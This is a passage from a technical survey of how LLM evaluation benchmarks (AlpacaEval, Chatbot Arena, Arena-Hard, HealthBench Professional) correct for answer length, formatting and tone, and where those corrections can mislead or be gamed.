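Suppose a model's answers average 1,800 characters longer than the baseline's, with a standard deviation of 600, so most differences are two to four times the standard deviation. The regression's tanh function is nearly flat in that range, rising only from 0.96 to just under 1. The length term is therefore close to φ on almost every prompt, and the regression can estimate little more than the sum of θ and φ from the verdicts.

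If the model wins 60% of the time, that sum is about 0.4. With θ = 0.4 and φ = 0, length has no effect, and the model would also win 60% at equal length. With θ = −0.6 and φ = 1, it would win only 35% at equal length. Both fit the verdicts almost equally well, so the penalty on φ tips the fit towards the smaller coefficient, and the model keeps most of its lead. The penalty, which defends against truncation, can therefore weaken the correction for models that are always verbose.

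*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* suggests that something like this may have happened in one of its own experiments, which fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on answers written by GPT-4 Turbo. The model's answers grew by 1,883 characters on average, and its LC win rate rose by 7.0 points. On MixEval-Hard, a benchmark that checks answers against known correct ones, its best checkpoint gained only 2.5 points. Training the same starting model on GPT-4 Turbo's light revisions of that model's own answers, with a different training objective, raised its MixEval-Hard score by 7.7 points but its LC win rate by only 5.1, and its answers grew by just 520 characters.

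The evidence is circumstantial. An average increase in length does not show how many answers stayed close to the baseline's length, and a model can improve at open-ended requests without getting more factual questions right. The two gains were also closer on a later version of MixEval-Hard, at 5.1 and 6.0 points. The paper presents a violation of overlap only as a possibility.

The paper proposes prompting a model for shorter or longer answers whenever its answer lengths overlap too little with the baseline's. The judge would then read answers near the baseline's length, and the regression would no longer have to extrapolate. The paper does not test this remedy. Asking for brevity can change more than length, so the extra answers may not represent what the model normally writes. Someone also has to decide how much overlap is enough.

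An experiment by Hu and colleagues shows how the correction behaves as overlap shrinks. They had GPT-4 Turbo answer the AlpacaEval prompts within five length ranges and compared the results with the usual baseline answers, which also came from GPT-4 Turbo and averaged 364 words.

| Requested length (words) | Average length (words) | Raw win rate | LC win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7 | 43.8 |
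| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3 | 47.4 |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6 | 51.0 |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2 | 54.3 |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0 | 36.2 |

The two scores agree, as expected, where the average length is close to the baseline's. Across the first four ranges, the raw win rate varies by about 50 points and the LC win rate by about 10. The LC win rate drops by 18 points in the last range, although the judge still prefers those answers on two thirds of prompts.

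Hu and colleagues suggest that excessive length makes answers less consistent. That would explain the small fall in the raw win rate, but hardly the 18-point drop in the corrected one. Extrapolation is a plausible cause, since answers averaging two and a half times the baseline's length probably include few near that baseline length. If so, the error lowered the verbose answers' corrected win rate, whereas in the earlier example the penalty on φ protected them. The direction of the extrapolation error depends on how the small remaining differences in length happen to line up with the verdicts.

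### Newer judges and benchmarks

A more accurate judge would not prevent the truncation attack. If the truncated answers in the constructed example won 0.1% of the time instead of 1%, the predicted win rate at equal length would still be about 90%, because the error comes from the regression, which runs after the judge has scored the answers.

Newer judges have other weaknesses. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and o1 sometimes accepted near-empty answers as correct. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) altered the texts that judges graded, for instance by paraphrasing them, and found that no judge was robust on every benchmark. Neither study tested a length correction.

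AlpacaEval has changed little. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software vendor's guide, its maintainers last updated the official leaderboard in December 2024. They added GPT-4.1 as an optional judge in August 2025, but results from that judge are not comparable with the published ones.

Researchers still use the score, sometimes with more confidence than the evidence supports. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) states that the LC win rate removes length bias and reports that it stayed within one or two points of the raw win rate. But the source text largely determines how long a translation should be, so there may have been little length bias to remove. The close agreement doesn't show how the correction would perform on open-ended requests.

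Arena-Hard v2.0's documentation, as Yorke notes, recommends Gemini 2.5 as the judge together with style control. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) describes the option that corrects for length alone. The benchmark fits a Bradley–Terry model, which turns pairwise comparison results into a rating for each model, and includes the relative difference in length as an extra input. This correction uses only the judge's existing verdicts, so the overlap condition still matters.

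Truncation should be less effective on Arena-Hard than on AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for each model, which a developer can shape through that model's answers. Arena-Hard fits a common coefficient jointly with all the model ratings, so one entrant has much less influence over it. If the other models had fixed φ at 0.8 in the constructed example, the predicted win rate at equal length would be about 18% rather than 90%. The drawback is that a common coefficient makes the same adjustment for a model that pads its answers and for one whose longer answers contain more information. Neither paper tested whether Arena-Hard resists truncation in practice.

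*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* compared several ways of controlling length during training, and one of the policies it evaluated wrote much longer answers than the rest. The researchers also supplemented the corrected score with direct comparisons between policies and had a second judge, Qwen3.5-397B, score the same answers. A second judge can show whether a result depends on one judge's preferences, but rescoring the same answers does not change their lengths, so any poor overlap in length between policies remains.

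A developer could also raise a model's score by choosing among repeated runs of the judge, which a length correction does not prevent. Yorke used Arena-Hard's own method to score three unchanged runs with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and ranked GPT-4.1 mini among 27 other models. GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th, so a developer free to publish the best run could have gained four places without changing any answers.

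## Style and sentiment control in Chatbot Arena

Arena-Hard's style correction comes from Chatbot Arena, where people, rather than an LLM judge, choose between two answers. It resembles AlpacaEval's regression but corrects for human preferences, which are harder to call a bias. An LLM judge stands in for people, so it departs from that standard if it favours length more than they do, but there is no such outside standard for human voters.

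### From votes to ratings

A model's share of wins in the Arena depends partly on which opponents it happened to face. The Bradley–Terry model allows for this by giving each model a strength β and predicting each vote from the difference between two strengths:

P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B)

A logistic regression estimates each model's strength. Each vote is a row of data with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all others, and the outcome is 1 if the left model won. The regression finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, so a win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one.

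Adding the same constant to every strength doesn't change any prediction, so leaderboards fix a reference point and rescale, typically with 1000 + 400β / ln(10), where β is a model's strength. On this scale, a 400-point lead means 10 to 1 odds of winning a vote, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes.

The method assumes that a model's strength against every opponent can be captured in a single score. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that this assumption fails in Arena votes between similar models. Style control does not fix this because it only shifts the scores, while similarity changes the scale on which they are compared.

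### Four style terms

In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* added four features to the regression: the length of the answer in tokens, and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The prediction becomes

P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each z measures how the two answers differ in one feature, and each γ is a coefficient that all models share. The ranking then uses only the strengths β. To get z, the analyst first computes

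(feature_A − feature_B) / (feature_A + feature_B)

and then standardizes the result so that the coefficients are comparable.

Dividing the difference in length by the combined length makes it relative. A gap of 20 tokens becomes about 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens (20 / 1,020) and about 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20 / 60), so it counts about 17 times as much for the shorter pair. AlpacaEval's length term starts from the plain difference, so it would treat both pairs alike.

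LMSYS fitted the regression with length, with formatting and with both:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

A coefficient of 0.249 means that, between equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of the time, which is equivalent to a lead of about 43 rating points. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of lists raises the chance of winning from 50% to less than 51%.

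Length was the dominant factor. Adding it to the regression reduced the coefficient for lists by almost three quarters, presumably because long answers tend to contain lists, but adding formatting hardly changed the coefficient for length.

The correction changed the overall ranking considerably (several models can share a rank):

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
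|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

LMSYS lists Llama-3.1-405B among the models that rose substantially, although its overall rank stayed at 6. It moved ahead of GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, which had shared that rank, and rose from 4th to 3rd on difficult prompts. On those prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first and GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th.

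Claude 3 Opus gained more from the formatting control than from the length control, even though the formatting coefficients were small. A model's change in rank also depends on how much its style differs from that of other models and on how close their ratings are.

The coefficients can be quite different in other sets of votes. For *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train an assistant from the same base model, then asked people to compare the assistants. The researchers estimated the four style coefficients in two rounds of voting in October 2026. In the first round, lists (0.29) and bold text (0.22) had larger coefficients than length (0.17), whose confidence interval included zero. In the second, the coefficient for length rose to 0.39 and the one for bold text fell to about zero. Each estimate used only about 800 to 1,100 votes, and the models had changed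 between rounds, so the shift may not reflect a change in voters' taste. But it is a reason to re-estimate the coefficients for each set of votes instead of copying published ones.

### The same regression with an LLM judge

LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* documentation describes an automatic substitute for the Arena. It takes 500 difficult requests from Arena users and has GPT-4 Turbo compare each model's answer with one from a fixed baseline, an early version of GPT-4. To apply style control, the analyst treats the judge's verdicts as votes and fits the same regression.

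Without the style terms, estimating a model's strength adds no information beyond its win rate. Every comparison is against the same baseline, so a model with win rate w has a strength of ln(w / (1 − w)) relative to it. For instance, a 75% win rate gives a strength of ln(3), or about 1.1.

With style terms added, the regression has to separate a model's strength from its style. It fits a strength for each model, so the length coefficient depends on whether models win more often on prompts where their answers are relatively longer. The result describes the LLM judge's preferences, which may be stronger or weaker than those of Arena voters.

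Style control also brought the benchmark's ranking closer to the Arena's. But the Arena's ranking was style-controlled too, so the gain shows only that the two corrected rankings agree more closely, not that either better reflects the quality of the answers.

### Emoji and tone

By early 2025, new models in the Arena seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones. That April, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added each answer's emoji count and tone to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and was told to ignore the user's messages.

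| Feature | All features | Emoji and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | – |
| Headers | 0.029 | – |
| Lists | 0.020 | – |
| Bold | 0.014 | – |
| Emojis | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |

Voters slightly favoured warm answers over neutral ones, and emojis made almost no difference. Length remained by far the largest factor. With the new controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

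In direct comparisons, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to requests such as "Roast me." These percentages are not adjusted for length or for which model wrote the answer, so they probably overstate the effect of tone.

Style control was still an optional view in April 2025, so long answers raised a model's default rank as much as before. This makes it unlikely that developers turned to tone because length had stopped helping, which would have been a step towards bias substitution. The analysts had probably measured an existing preference that the first version of style control left out.

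The Llama case fits this explanation. Willison (2025) quotes the Arena as saying that the experimental Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. Developers who tune a model to win votes have reason to make its responses both long and friendly, whether or not anyone corrects for length.

The coefficients cannot settle the question, because developers could start exploiting a preference for warmth that voters had always had. A better test would apply one tone classifier to answers from models released in three periods: before August 2024, from then until style control became the default in May 2025, and after that. If the correction shifted optimization toward warmth, length and formatting should level off after the default changed, and warmth should rise faster than before. The analyst would also need an independent measure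 of quality, since warmer answers may be better in other ways too. Public Arena datasets that include both votes and answers would supply some of the data, but none of these studies ran the test.

### Is style part of quality?

The main objection to the method, which LMSYS itself raised, is that step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better, like the needed step in the earlier medical example. With the 2024 coefficient, the regression subtracts roughly 43 points from the score of a model whose answers are one standard deviation longer than its opponents', whether the extra text is an explanation or filler.

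The strength terms do not solve this problem because they account for how good a model is on average, but not for the possibility that its longer answers are its better ones. LMSYS called the analysis observational and planned to run randomized trials of length and formatting. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which covers July 2025 to October 2026, lists none.

Comparing evenly matched models provides a partial check. Liu (2026) predicted the winners of 98,000 Arena comparisons from eleven style features, without using the meaning of the answers. The predictions ranked a random win above a random loss 65.6% of the time. This fell to 58.5% for models whose overall win rates were within 5 points, still above the 53% achieved by knowing which models were competing.

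The coefficient for word count was 76% smaller in these close contests, which suggests that length predicts wins largely because stronger models write more. The data do not establish Liu's conclusion that formatting decides contests between evenly matched models, because two models of equal average strength can still differ in quality on a given prompt, and the better answer may also be better organized.

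Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, compared corrected rankings with outside measures, using about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a chatbot arena run by the French government. Controlling for formatting moved Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. Yet the formatting-controlled ranking agreed slightly less than the raw ranking with each of the seven capability benchmarks they used. The correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, fell from 0.717 to 0.703. Adding controls for length and language reduced it to 0.635.

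None of the differences between the raw and formatting-controlled rankings was statistically clear, and the index did not cover GPT-5.3. Capability benchmarks also do not measure how well a model explains something to an ordinary user. Still, if style control mainly removed a superficial bias, one would expect these correlations to improve at least somewhat. Huang and colleagues also found no improvement. Across their ten models, benchmark progress correlated at 0.73 with the raw human ratings and at 0.72 with the style-controlled ones.

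In the French data, a one-standard-deviation increase in vocabulary variety was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning, compared with 8.3% for length. The two measures are almost unrelated. An analyst could control for variety too, but answers may have a more varied vocabulary because they are more specific. Analysts therefore have to decide what counts as quality before they choose which features to control for.

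One objection to style control is that style belongs in the ranking because it is part of what users want. LMSYS partly accepts this, writing that "it's not just what you say, but how you say it." Formatting can also help people understand a text. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar cues improved learning on average. Those studies were of teaching materials, so the benefit may be smaller for chatbot answers.

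However, voters can genuinely prefer a style that doesn't make an answer more useful. In Compar:IA votes cast after one exchange, each additional standard deviation of bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning, compared with 7.4% after several exchanges. This may be because bold text impresses voters when they have little else to judge by. But users choose which conversations to continue, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways.

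Users may also disagree about style, and a single style coefficient would then be right for few of them. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, ranked models separately for 115 active Arena users. On average, their rankings had a correlation with the overall ranking of 0.04 using Bradley–Terry strengths, but 0.43 using Elo ratings, which are updated after each vote. The users submitted 59 different prompts each on average, spread over as many as 20 models, so random error could produce much of the apparent disagreement.

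An episode in RSI Arena shows that length is hard to separate from quality even after a correction. After the first round, each agent received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes. The median answer from the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grew from 61 tokens to 508. The model's style-controlled rating went from 207 points below that of an NVIDIA reference model to 35 points below.

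The longer answers may have been more complete, since many of the earlier ones were extremely short. The regression may also have removed too little of the advantage of length. On benchmarks, the model closed only 4 percentage points more of the gap between the base model and the reference, but those benchmarks mostly test narrower skills than answering people's questions, so the scores don't clearly support either explanation. Another model gained 98 points with almost no change in answer length, so the votes also helped agents make improvements unrelated to length.

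The raw ranking better predicts which model people will choose when each answers in its default style. The controlled ranking estimates which model they would choose if the answers looked more alike. This is useful to someone who can ask for a shorter answer or a different layout. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, along with experiments that vary the formatting of otherwise identical answers.

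### SEAL Showdown

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a competing leaderboard based on human votes. Users of a chat application occasionally see two answers side by side in the middle of a conversation, one of them from the model they were already using. The leaderboard's Bradley–Terry regression controls for differences in token count, Markdown formatting and loading time. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20% of the time, while those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

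With all three controls, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 1st to 4th and GPT-5 Chat rose from 2nd to 1st. The Gemini models wrote the longest answers. Controlling for Markdown alone raised OpenAI's o3 from 9th to 5th. o3 often returned plain text through its API, and Scale AI had chosen not to prompt models for Markdown. The o3 case is a relatively strong one for correction, since a short instruction might have removed the disadvantage without changing the content.

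It is harder to decide whether to control for loading time. Users tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load, perhaps because they associated the wait with careful thought. But models with extended thinking are slower because they generate reasoning before they answer, and in tests of Claude models the thinking versions did better than the ordinary ones on hard prompts. Controlling for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking from 2nd to 7th. On hard prompts, this correction may penalize the reasoning that improved the answer, just as a length control can penalize a worked explanation. Scale AI acknowledges that unobserved confounders could explain the associations between style and votes.

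### The default ranking in late 2026

The Arena's main text leaderboard now applies style control by default. Huang and colleagues date the change to May 2025, and the changelog lists no reversal through late October 2026. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control.

The search leaderboard is an exception. Arena returned it to ordinary Bradley–Terry ratings by default in August 2025, after noticing that style affects votes on search answers differently. It has announced no change since.

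The default correction does not appear to include tone or emojis. Chen and colleagues had planned to extend sentiment control to all categories, but Huang and colleagues, who modelled their ratings on the Arena's in October 2026, controlled only for length, headers, lists and bold text.

In May 2026 the Arena added two more terms for votes collected during ordinary chats. One corrects for the advantage an answer gets from being shown on the left, and the other for the advantage a model gets when the earlier replies were written by a model from the same organization. The position correction is much easier to justify than a length control, because an answer's position on the screen cannot make its content better.

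## The fixed length adjustment in HealthBench Professional

AlpacaEval and the Arena estimate their corrections from the same verdicts they correct. For HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark released in 2026, OpenAI instead set the correction in advance. Every model gains or loses the same number of points per character.

### Why longer answers collect more points

HealthBench Professional has 525 conversations written by physicians. Anthropic, which tests Claude on the benchmark, describes the conversations as a mix of clinical consultations, documentation and research tasks. The model being tested replies to each conversation, and an LLM judge checks the reply against a rubric, a list of criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation. The score is roughly the share of available points that the reply earns. OpenAI's older HealthBench works the same way and has 5,000 conversations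 and more than 48,000 criteria.

Under this system, even a judge with no bias toward long answers would tend to give them more points. Suppose a doctor asks what could explain a patient's low sodium, and the rubric has five criteria, each naming a cause the answer should mention. An answer that discusses only the three most likely causes can meet at most three criteria. One that lists fifteen causes may meet all five, although the doctor then has to work out which of the fifteen matter. The ten irrelevant causes don't lower the score unless a criterion penalizes them.

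OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards), gives this reason for the correction. It also acknowledges that longer answers may be better when the added information is valuable. A more accurate judge would not solve the problem, because the advantage comes from how the rubric adds up points.

### The formula and its slope

The benchmark has no baseline answer to compare lengths with, so the formula uses a fixed reference of 2,000 characters:

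adjusted score = raw score − c × (length − 2,000)

Length is the number of characters in the final answer, excluding any hidden reasoning. For HealthBench Professional, c is 0.00294 points per character on a 100-point scale, or 1.47 points per 500 characters. A 3,000-character answer loses 2.94 points, and a 1,000-character answer gains 2.94.

The reference length doesn't affect the ranking because changing it shifts every model's score equally. Lowering it to 1,500 characters, for example, would take 1.47 points from every model. The slope c does affect the ranking, because it determines how much a difference in length changes the score.

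OpenAI estimated the slope by running several of its own models at different verbosity settings. This is better than estimating it from a leaderboard, where stronger models may also write more. But the slope includes all the points that extra text earns, deserved or not, and the adjustment deducts them all. A longer answer therefore gains from its extra text only if that text earns points at a higher rate than it did for OpenAI's models.

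The slope is 2.99 points per 500 characters for HealthBench, 3.92 for its difficult subset, HealthBench Hard, and only 0.20 for HealthBench Consensus. Models score about 95 on Consensus, which leaves little room for longer responses to raise the score. If later models score similarly high on the other two versions, slopes estimated on today's models will be too steep for them.

### Effects on published rankings

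The August system card gives raw scores, adjusted scores and average lengths for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Professional, raw | Professional, adjusted | Length (characters) | HealthBench, raw | HealthBench, adjusted | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.6 | 54.0 | 2,894 | 52.1 | 55.0 | 1,514 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.8 | 44.1 | 2,920 | 50.7 | 53.3 | 1,567 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 40.7 | 38.4 | 2,775 | 50.9 | 51.4 | 1,922 |
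| GPT-5.3 Instant | 33.8 | 32.9 | 2,285 | 47.9 | 49.6 | 1,724 |

The order on HealthBench Professional stays the same. The models are at least six points apart, and their deductions differ by less than two.

On HealthBench, however, the adjustment reverses the order of GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI writes that Luna improved on GPT-5.5 Instant "on every evaluation", but for HealthBench this is true only after the adjustment. Luna's raw score was about the same as GPT-5.5 Instant's, and its answers were 18% shorter. GPT-5.6 Sol's reported gain of 3.6 points over GPT-5.5 Instant consists of 1.2 points from the rubric and 2.4 from writing about 400 fewer characters. Those 2.4 points are an improvement only if the shorter answers left out nothing readers needed.

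The adjustment matters more when models differ more in length. The KMed team at NAVER, a South Korean internet company, trained a medical model from Google's Gemma 4 and compared it with larger models. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives these scores for the models without extended thinking:

| Model | Professional, raw | Professional, adjusted | Hard, raw | Hard, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
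| Claude Opus 5 | 67.94 | 57.76 | 38.29 | 31.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.36 | 59.08 | 38.59 | 41.21 |
| KMed-31B | 50.20 | 43.10 | 41.87 | 25.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.92 | 34.17 | 22.95 | 18.50 |

On HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 5.6 points before the adjustment and trails it by 1.3 afterwards. The deductions imply average lengths of about 5,500 characters for Claude and 3,100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At those lengths, any slope above about 1.19 points per 500 characters puts GPT-5.6 Sol ahead. OpenAI's slope is 1.47, so an estimate 20% lower would have left Claude ahead. OpenAI estimated the slope from its own models, and Claude's score could easily rise with length at a different rate.

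With the length adjustment, KMed-31B drops from first to third on HealthBench Hard, and its gain over Gemma, the model it started from, shrinks from 18.9 points to 6.8. Part of its training used an LLM judge's rubric scores as the reward, with no explicit constraint on length. Its answers grew to about 4,100 characters, from roughly 2,600 for Gemma. The rubric reward may have encouraged this, but the model had also learned from another model's answers, which could have made it wordier. The adjustment shows that much of the raw gain came with extra text, but not how much of that text was padding.

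Adjusted scores from different testers are hard to compare. Anthropic reports that the length adjustment lowered Claude Opus 5's score on HealthBench Professional from 73.4 to 59.8, which implies answers of about 6,600 characters. In OpenAI's launch table for *GPT-6 Astra*, Claude Opus 5 has an adjusted score of 56.4. Anthropic ran the model at maximum effort and used Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, while OpenAI used GPT-5.4 as the judge. The 3.4-point difference is larger than the lead that GPT-5.6 Sol gained over Claude in NAVER's test.

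The launch table gives only adjusted scores for this benchmark. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 58.1, below the older Claude Fable 5's 60.9. The newer model may have given worse answers, or equally good ones that were about 950 characters longer. OpenAI also used Claude Opus 5 as a fallback when Fable 5.1 requests were refused, which could have affected the score. Raw scores and average lengths would let readers distinguish between some of these explanations.

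### A variant with a safety rule

In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (November 2026), Zhao, Yang and colleagues use a similar adjustment for a Chinese medical benchmark and describe in more detail how they estimated it. They tested ten systems on 852 written clinical scenarios and 365 real laboratory reports, among other tasks. To estimate the slope, they asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to a third of these items.

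| Model | Slope, written scenarios (points per 500 characters) | Slope, laboratory reports (points per 500 characters) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.1 | 2.9 |

The researchers averaged the four slopes and applied the result, about 2.9 points per 500 characters, to all ten systems. On the written scenarios, this slope is too low for DeepSeek and too high for Qwen. Both estimates are imprecise, but their near-twofold difference is a reason to doubt that OpenAI's slope fits every other company's models to within 20%.

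The reference lengths are the median lengths of the ten systems' ordinary answers, which are 1,151 characters for the written scenarios and 1,730 for the laboratory reports. They would change with a different group of systems, whereas OpenAI's 2,000 characters is fixed.

The adjustment did not change the ranking on laboratory reports. On the written scenarios, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro fell from second to fourth, and Kimi-K3 rose from fourth to second. Doubao's answers averaged 2,181 characters and Kimi's 933, while their raw scores were about one point apart. Kimi would have moved ahead of Doubao even with Qwen's lower slope, so this reversal is much less sensitive to the slope than the one between Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol.

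Zhao and colleagues also score an answer zero, both before and after the adjustment, if it contains a safety-critical error such as altering a laboratory value or misusing a treatment threshold. Without this rule, a 730-character interpretation of a laboratory report could contain such an error and still gain 5.75 points for being short.

The rule does not protect useful advice that the rubric's writers did not anticipate. For example, a warning about when to seek emergency care makes an answer longer, so the answer loses points if no criterion rewards the warning. The HealthBench formula has the same weakness.

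The points that the adjustment removes may also be deserved. On 1,296 criteria, the automatic judge agreed with the majority of three physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with each other. This suggests that the judge mostly gives credit for things an answer actually contains, although the check did not compare short and long answers. The rubric may give some of those things more weight than a reader would. For instance, many criteria require the answer to name a supporting guideline, although the prompts contain no request for one. The researchers defend these criteria by arguing that a named source lets a clinician verify the advice.

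They describe the adjusted scores as a sensitivity analysis and state that the adjustment does not remove the influence of length.

### Fixed and refitted slopes

A model's answers cannot change a fixed slope, so shortening selected answers cannot distort it the way it can distort AlpacaEval's per-model length coefficient. A fixed slope also needs no overlap in length, so it works for a model that never writes a short answer.

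The fixed slope assumes that extra text adds the same number of points for every model and at every length. AlpacaEval's length term levels off when answers differ greatly in length, but OpenAI's formula stays linear. It subtracted 13.6 points from Claude Opus 5's score in Anthropic's test. If the sixth thousand characters add fewer points than the third, that deduction is too large.

A fixed slope also limits what a developer can gain by shortening answers. A blank answer is 2,000 characters below the reference length, so the adjustment adds 5.88 points to its HealthBench Professional score. A blank that earns nothing from the rubric would beat a 3,000-character answer only if that answer's raw score were below 8.8, so few developers would have reason to shorten answers that far.

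The adjustment is more worrying on HealthBench Hard, where a blank answer gains 15.7 points and a 3,000-character answer needs a raw score of at least 23.5 to do better. A model that left every answer blank would score 15.7, less than three points below Gemma's adjusted score in NAVER's test. That model would be easy to spot, but one that gave very short refusals to the questions it found hardest could gain in the same way less obviously. These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured in an actual attack. Blank answers would do worse if the rubric penalized omissions. The Chinese benchmark treats some omissions, such as leaving out a required calculation, as safety-critical errors, so its safety rule would hold some blank answers at zero.

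For ordinary answers, the adjustment reduces the benefit of adding speculative material but doesn't remove it. Adding a 100-character sentence lowers the score on HealthBench Professional by about 0.29 points. If the sentence might meet a criterion worth 5 points, adding it raises the score on average whenever its chance of success is above 6%. On HealthBench Hard, the chance has to be above 16%. A developer optimizing the adjusted score should cut repetition and pleasantries, but would still have reason to list unlikely diagnoses in case the rubric mentions them.

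Responses from OpenAI's own models have not become steadily shorter. From GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant, average response length increased on all four versions of the benchmark. From GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell on three and rose slightly on HealthBench Professional. OpenAI publishes adjusted scores, but this doesn't establish that it uses them to train or select models.

Direct comparisons by physicians could help check the slope. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a panel of physicians who compared answers from several models and other physicians. They rated 3,500 responses for accuracy, completeness, communication and helpfulness for health decisions. If the slope is right, adjusted scores should predict such ratings better than raw scores, particularly when two models' answers differ greatly in length. Physicians may favour long answers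 too, so a stronger test would also measure whether they make better decisions after reading them.

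## What judges reward when the content is held fixed

OpenAI estimated its length slope by running models at different verbosity settings, which changes what an answer contains as well as how long it is. Researchers can separate the two by editing finished answers. They add headings or padding or change the tone, keep the facts the same, and record how the judge's verdict changes.

### What an edit can isolate

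Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, explain the advantage of edits using reward models. Suppose the negative film reviews in a dataset also contain more typos. A reward model that responds only to spelling will give those reviews lower scores, and a comparison of averages will make it look as if the model dislikes negative reviews. The quantity of interest is the average effect of the feature alone,

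E[ R(x, y with the feature) − R(x, y without it) ]

where R is the score, x is the prompt, and the two versions of the answer y are otherwise identical. Ordinary data contain only one version of each answer, and an edit supplies the other. The researcher then doesn't need to measure everything else that might differ between long and short answers. Overlap is no longer a problem either, since anyone can write a short version of a verbose model's answer.

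In the earlier medical example, adding empty words to the shorter answer would show whether the judge was rewarding the needed step or the extra length.

A language model usually makes the edits, and it often changes more than it should. *VoirDire* (2026) reuses answers that GPT-4 had rewritten with richer formatting or added references, and notes that the rewrites can also rephrase or expand the answers. The padding prompt in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) forbids new facts but allows extra examples that restate existing points, and a reader may find such examples useful.

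Reber and colleagues correct for the accidental changes a model makes when rewriting a text by having it rewrite twice. If the model fixes typos whenever it rewrites, comparing an original with its rewrite mixes the effect of tone with the effect of spelling. So they have the model change the tone and then change it back, and compare the two rewrites, which both have clean spelling. This works if the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effect on the score adds to that of the tone. Rewrites that change length probably violate the first condition, because lengthening tends to add material and shortening tends to remove it.

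### Formatting and length preferences by judge

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compares five judges on pairs of answers written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 50 pairs, the same content appears in markdown and in plain prose. In another 50, one answer expands the other without adding facts. A fair judge would call every pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the markdown (or longer) answer minus the share on which it picks the other, so it runs from −1 to 1. The paper also reports how often each judge agreed with human votes on 400 pairs from MT-Bench.

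| Judge | Markdown bias | Length bias | Length bias, combined prompt | Human agreement | Human agreement, combined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | +0.36 | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 58.0% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | +0.56 | 65.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.28 | 65.0% | 65.7% |

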